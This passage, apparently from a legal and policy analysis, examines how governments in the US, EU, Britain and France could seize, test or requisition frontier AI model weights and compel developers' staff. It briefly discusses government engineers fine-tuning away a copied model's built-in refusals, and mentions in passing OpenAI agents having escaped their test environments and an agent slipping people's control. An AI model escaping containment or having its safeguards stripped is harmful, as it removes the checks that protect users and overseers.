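| Newer versions | The developer or a competitor | Officials would need another purchase or another order |
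| Researchers' unwritten knowledge | The researchers themselves | They can refuse to help |

Apple's dispute with the FBI suggests how much the missing knowledge can matter. One of Apple's engineers said that even with the source code and signature, the government "would have insufficient knowledge of Apple's software and design protocols to be effective". The government repeated this to show it needed Apple's help. However, the Army might only want to run a finished model as it is, which is easier than changing Apple's software, as the FBI wanted to do.

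Cloud companies and contractors could probably run a seized model. Amazon and Google already sell access to Claude from their own data centres, and the Pentagon has used an installed version that Anthropic could not access. Many companies also run open-weight models without help from the developers. With the right software and chips, an experienced contractor could have a copied model working fairly soon.

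A cloud company might not want to run a seized model. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, and any cloud company that took the job would worry its other AI customers. The government could respond with a rated order. Encryption could be a bigger obstacle. If the developer encrypted the weights and kept the keys, officials who took the files from a cloud company couldn't use them until they also got the keys, as they did from Lavabit.

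A government would find it much harder to keep up with competitors than to run the copy. In his hypothetical account of a government forcing its way into a developer, jhallard expects a model obtained this way to fall behind the best closed models within a quarter. He thinks that within a year it might be worse than what skilled hobbyists can run at home. Those dates are one engineer's guesses, but a government that wanted to stay at the frontier would need new models, and therefore the people who make them.

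### Staff who can leave

Ordinary law does not let officials force those people to work. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, so the government generally cannot make it a crime to quit a job. Courts also refuse to order employees to perform personal services, even under a signed contract. California law generally prevents employers from stopping staff from joining a competitor.

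The main exception is a military draft, which the Supreme Court held in 1918 is not involuntary servitude. Congress passed a law for drafting doctors in 1950 and could try something similar for AI engineers, but the president cannot draft anyone today without a new law. In 1946 Truman asked Congress for authority to draft striking railway workers. The House approved the proposal 306 to 13, but the Senate rejected it 70 to 13.

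Even if a government drafted researchers, it could not make them do their best work. In jhallard's scenario, the developer obeys an order to retrain its model but takes twice as long as usual, because staff stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four important people then leave within a month, and reorganising their teams slows down the whole company.

He also thinks this protection may not last, because developers are trying to automate their own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one run by 15 executives and a great deal of software would look more like an ordinary defence contractor. Officials can pressure executives through board seats, regulation and personal liability.

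### Refusals that come with the copy

A copied model would still refuse some requests, because that behavior is in its weights. In jhallard's scenario, the military's new model will not sort intercepted emails and phone calls, because it cannot tell whether they come from domestic surveillance. The developer's separate filters would not be copied with the weights, so they would no longer block officials' requests.

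Government engineers could try to train the refusals away. Hobbyists have done this to many open-weight models with fairly little extra training. But the same training might make the model less accurate or more likely to follow instructions an enemy has hidden in a document. The military would need more assurance than a hobbyist that the model was free of such problems, and its engineers would have to test for them without the developer's records of how the model normally behaves.

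This route gives the government a legal advantage. If government engineers alter the copy, the developer is not forced to write code or express values it rejects, so the compelled-speech argument largely no longer applies. The developer would have to rely on the limits of the statute and its own claim to compensation.

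## What powers do Britain and the European Union hold?

European governments have the same reasons as the American government to want access to or control of frontier models, but nearly all the leading developers are American, and even London-based Google DeepMind has an American owner. The European Union has an express legal right to test a frontier model but no power to seize one. British government testers need developers' consent, but ministers have emergency powers to confiscate property that are much broader than any an American president has in peacetime.

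### Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", which include all frontier models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

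| Article | What the Commission may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess whether the developer is complying |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts | The answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks |
| 93 | Request compliance or safety measures, or that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is necessary and appropriate; safety measures also require a serious concern arising from an evaluation |
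| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules or refused one of these requests, intentionally or negligently |

Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documents that the AI Act requires developers to write, plus any other information it needs to judge compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). This power resembles section 705 of the Defense Production Act, but because the AI Act is a safety law, the Commission can ask about safety without connecting its questions to the defence industry.

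Under Article 92, the power to inspect a model also includes the power to test it, a point American law leaves open. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, officials may request access to a model through programming interfaces (the channels that let other software query it) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The AI Office must first consult a board of member-state representatives. The request must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

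### Does Article 92 reach the weights?

Article 92 of the Act does not mention weights, but the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) list access to weights, to the infrastructure that hosts the model and to the state of the system while it runs. Testers may receive every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also tell the developer to turn off logging so the company cannot watch what the testers try. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

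A developer could object that such rules may fill in the details of the Act but may not extend it, and that legislators considered what to include and chose source code. The objection is unlikely to succeed, because "including" introduces an example, not a complete list, and testers sometimes need the weights to find out whether a model has hidden abilities.

Access to the weights does not necessarily include a right to copy them. A developer may let its engineers run experiments on the weights without letting them take the weights out of the building, and an official with employee-level access could face the same restriction. The Commission would have a stronger claim to a copy if it could show that testing on the developer's machines would distort the results. It would still have to protect the developer's trade secrets under Article 78 of the Act. It could use the copy only for the evaluation,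 and nothing in these articles would let it pass the weights to a national military such as the French army.

The detailed rules also let the Commission, in an urgent case, keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it makes a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. The Act does not expressly provide for such interim orders against these models, so this rule is more open to challenge than the one on weights. The Commission would probably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the rule only settles the procedure.

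### How the Act binds an American developer

The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Selling access over the internet counts, so a developer cannot avoid the Act by keeping its weights outside the EU. A non-EU developer must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact about the model.

The Commission relies on fines and on access to the market. It cannot send officers to Virginia to collect the files, and Articles 91 to 93 do not let it force its way into a data centre in Dublin. A developer with worldwide sales of €40 billion would risk a fine of €1.2 billion for refusing an evaluation. The Commission could collect the fine from the company's European bank accounts and customers, but an American court would probably not help, because American courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties.

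A developer can ask the EU's courts in Luxembourg to annul a decision requiring access. The lawsuit does not suspend the decision, so the developer would need a separate interim order to avoid giving access while the case continues.

A developer can also stay out of Europe, since a model that it uses only internally or sells only to Americans is generally outside these articles. Research cited in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. The Commission can therefore demand much less from a developer that is willing to lose its European customers than from one that needs them.

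### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluations and how models are monitored after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

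The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may have led some recipients to think a reply was optional. According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model. But under Article 91, the provider of a model "shall" supply what the Commission requests, and Article 101 provides for fines if it does not.

On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had got out of their test environments, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October it was still reviewing how more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had replied to its requests, according to Arab 48's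 *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). By early December it had apparently not begun a formal evaluation, ordered a recall or imposed a fine.

### Seizure under national law: France

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty. The treaties leave national security to each state and do not interfere with national rules on property ownership. A member state that wanted to seize a model would therefore use its own law.

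France reformed its requisition law in August 2023. Under the Defence Code, the Council of Ministers can issue a decree, even in peacetime, when a present or foreseeable threat endangers activities essential to the nation, the protection of the population, the country's territory or its institutions. The decree can authorise officials to requisition any person, company, property or service needed to counter the threat.

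The French wording fits a frontier model far better than that of the American seizure statutes. French law has long treated intangible things as property, so officials would not need to argue that weights are "articles" or "materials". They could requisition the data centre's services at the same time. The same 2023 law lets the government require certain defence suppliers to put military orders first, much as the United States does with rated orders.

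French officials can also requisition people. In October 2022, prefects (the state's local representatives) used a related public-order power to make some striking refinery and fuel-depot workers return to work. An American government could not ordinarily compel a developer's engineers to work in this way, but the French government could not compel researchers in San Francisco.

Before 2023, French rules compensated owners for direct and certain material losses, but not for the profit they could have made from their property. If a court took that approach to a copied model, the developer might receive little, because it would still have its files.

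The EU's internal-market emergency regulation of 2024, which has applied since May 2026, contains no power to requisition anything. During a crisis, the member states' governments, acting in the Council, can activate an emergency mode for up to six months at a time. The Commission can then ask companies to give priority to orders for goods the crisis has made scarce. A company may decline if it gives reasons, and it risks a fine only if it agrees to give an order priority and then fails to do so. A model that customers use over the internet is unlikely to count as a scarce good.

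### The hotel and the oil wells

British ministers can still use some powers that the Crown held before Parliament existed, known as the royal prerogative. These include the power to take property to defend the country. Two cases show how much of this last power remains.

In May 1916 the War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel, on the Thames Embankment in London, as offices for the Royal Flying Corps. The owners gave it up under protest and later claimed compensation. The government argued that the prerogative let it take the building without any legal duty to pay. In *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the owners because Parliament's laws on taking land for defence required payment. When a statute regulates something the government could otherwise do under the prerogative, the government must act under the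 statute and accept its conditions. Jackson reasoned similarly in *Youngstown* 32 years later.

*Burmah Oil v Lord Advocate* (1965) concerned property that no statute covered. In 1942 British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma so that the advancing Japanese army could not use them. By three votes to two, the Lords held that the prerogative had made the destruction lawful but that the government had to pay for it. The majority made an exception for damage in the course of battle, but this exception did not cover a planned demolition.

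Parliament then undid the companies' victory with the War Damage Act 1965, which retroactively abolished the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war or in contemplation of one. Congress could not have done that to an American owner protected by the Fifth Amendment.

Under the 1965 Act, a developer would have no common-law claim if the armed forces lawfully destroyed its data centre in wartime to keep a model from an enemy. But the Act does not mention property that the Crown takes for its own use, so the reasoning in *Burmah Oil* might still entitle the developer to payment if soldiers took its machines to run the model. Copying the weights fits neither case neatly, because officials would take something for their own use but leave the developer's files undamaged.

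Ministers would rarely need to test these questions, because Parliament can create a new power quickly. In a single day, Saturday 12 April 2025, it passed a law to stop the Chinese owner of British Steel from closing the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. The law let ministers direct how the company used its assets, and take control of them if it disobeyed. A government with a majority could pass a similar law for a data centre.

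### Emergency regulations

Ministers already have one very broad power. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations that can do anything an Act of Parliament could do, with a few exceptions. They may provide for "the requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)". The conditions are:

- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. War or terrorism counts if it threatens serious damage to national security. So does any event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, for example by cutting off electricity, or to the environment.
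- The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of the emergency, and are proportionate to it.
- The need is urgent, and existing laws would be too slow or might not be effective enough.

The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. They lapse if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them, and after 30 days at the latest even if it does. The government can make new ones.

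An attack on power stations using a frontier model would probably meet all three conditions if engineers at Britain's cyber agency thought they could stop it by studying the model's weights. Wanting the best model for military planning would not, because it is neither an emergency nor urgent.

English law may not treat model weights as "property". Courts have generally refused to treat information as property, and have let its holder sue for breach of confidence instead. A 2025 Act allows some digital things to be property, but the Law Commission, which proposed it, thought that ordinary digital files would not usually qualify because people can copy them without limit. This doubt matters less here than it would under an American statute, because the regulations can require the developer to hand over a copy even if the weights are not property.

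The 30-day limit also protects a developer less than it seems to, because when regulations lapse, anything officials lawfully did under them remains valid. A developer would therefore want the regulations to require officials to delete any copy of the weights.

Judges can strike down emergency regulations, but not Acts of Parliament. The Human Rights Act protects "possessions", which covers more than "property" has in English law, and human rights courts accept a taking without any payment only in exceptional circumstances. A government that took the weights for a month to stop an attack would have a reasonable defence, but not if it kept them for years and paid nothing. Ministers have been reluctant to use emergency regulations at all, and passed separate legislation in the 2020 pandemic.

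### Deals, communications and patents

Britain's other powers are available in peacetime, but each applies only in narrow circumstances. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can call in a deal that gives someone control of a company or an asset if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security. They normally have six months to do so after learning of the deal, and no more than five years after it happened. They can then block the deal, undo it or attach conditions, and a company that disobeys risks a fine of up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

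The National Security and Investment Act 2021 defines an asset to include information and techniques with economic value, such as source code, algorithms and software, so it almost certainly covers model weights. In July 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese company, although the deal involved no shares or factories. But ministers have no deal to call in for review if a developer sells nothing and keeps the same owners. When there is a deal, any conditions they impose have to address the risk it creates. Ministers could therefore stop the weights from going to a foreign buyer more easily than they could demand a copy for themselves.

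Under Britain's surveillance law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a technical capability notice can require a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help with warrants, for instance by being able to remove its own encryption. A national security notice can require other steps. A minister issues each notice with the approval of a judicial commissioner (a senior judge), and the company must not reveal it. The Act defines operators broadly, so the term probably includes a company whose chatbot stores users' conversations.

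These notices are designed for obtaining communications, so they suit a request for a suspect's chats but not one for the model itself. Diplomatic pressure can also limit their use. In early 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple a notice about encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to British customers, American officials objected, and in August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had backed down. Later reports described a second, narrower notice.

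A less noticed power in the same Act is better suited to obtaining model weights. An equipment interference warrant lets an intelligence agency break into computers to obtain communications or "any other information". Those words are wide enough to include a model, which the agency might copy without the developer ever finding out. The agency must show that the intrusion is necessary, for example for national security, and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must agree. The agency could more easily justify copying weights to investigate a model that had attacked a hospital than to avoid paying for a licence.

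British patent law gives the government powers similar to those in American law. Under section 22 of the Patents Act 1977, the head of the patent office can forbid an applicant to publish information that might harm national security. Ministers must review the order within nine months of the filing and at least once a year after that, and anyone who breaks it can be imprisoned for up to two years. Section 55 lets government departments and their authorised contractors use a patented invention for the services of the Crown if they pay for it. As in the United States, neither power would give the government a working model.

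### The AI Security Institute's missing right

Britain's AI Security Institute tests more frontier models than almost any other public body, but it has no statutory right to access them. It relies on voluntary agreements, which proved fragile in 2026. In September the institute said that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and newspapers reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In October the AI minister said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

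The legal position had not changed by the start of December. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British law. The committee wants a separate regulator that could pause dangerous training and prohibit a release (the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that he had asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

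The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which MPs were still debating in late November, might partly fill the gap. In October the government proposed a new clause on AI. Smith reads it as giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, because a developer whose model runs in a power company or data centre could count as a critical supplier. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information after an incident in which people lost control of an AI agent. He says the minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what the clause would cover.

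Both are opinion pieces, and Miller's company sells security software for AI agents. Still, the minister's difficulty suggests that the government had not yet decided how far the clause should go. Smith's reading would give Britain something comparable to the EU's power to test, while Miller's would mean that officials learned about a model only after it had done harm.

### Weights on a server in London

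Suppose an American developer keeps a copy of its newest model in a London data centre. Its British subsidiary rents the machines from a cloud company and uses them to serve customers in Britain and France. The files are encrypted, and the parent company in California controls the keys.

In ordinary times the British government could not demand the subsidiary's copy of the weights. The AI Security Institute could ask for it, but the subsidiary could refuse. Ministers might review the parent's licence to the subsidiary to use the weights, since the 2021 Act can cover deals within a corporate group. They would need to suspect that the licence itself created a risk, perhaps because a foreign fund owned part of the subsidiary.

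The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under direct regulation (Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). It would also let ministers direct regulated organisations to take specified steps for national security (BCS's *uk cyber security and resilience bill* (2026)). Ministers could plausibly tell a data centre to disconnect a model that was attacking British networks. An order to copy a customer's files would be much harder to connect with cyber security.

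In an emergency that met the conditions of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, officials could requisition the drives and the machines that same day, whoever owned them. American ownership would give the developer no immunity, because the property and the subsidiary are both in Britain.

Encryption would then be a bigger obstacle than physical access. A separate law, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, lets authorities require a person who has a key to disclose it, and refusing in a national security case carries up to five years in prison. The subsidiary's staff could truthfully say that they did not have one. But the servers have to decrypt the weights to run them, so officials who took over a working server might be able to copy the weights from its memory. If the parent had already revoked the keys from California, the officials would have only files they could not decrypt.

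The parent would also face pressure from its own government. American courts usually consider whether a company controls information rather than where it is stored. In 2018 Congress applied that test to customer data that American companies keep on foreign servers. An American order could therefore require the parent to produce, withdraw or delete the London copy. If the Commerce Department put weights back under export control, giving them to a British agency could require a licence. A 1980 British law lets ministers forbid companies in Britain to comply with some foreign trade measures, but it would bind the subsidiary, not the people in California who could revoke the keys.

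If a developer sells a model in France, the European Commission could demand an evaluation under EU law, even if the weights are on a server in London. A French requisition order would have no force in Britain, since one state cannot seize property on another's territory. If the server were outside Paris, the French government could requisition it under its Defence Code, and British ministers would have to ask France for help.

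A developer can avoid most of this by choosing where to store its model weights. If it kept them in Virginia and served London over the internet, British officials could block the service or fine the subsidiary, but there would be nothing in the country to requisition. The service would be somewhat slower, and the developer would lose some customers who insist on local storage. Those drawbacks may be acceptable for the newest model, while an older one that competitors have already matched could stay in London at little risk.
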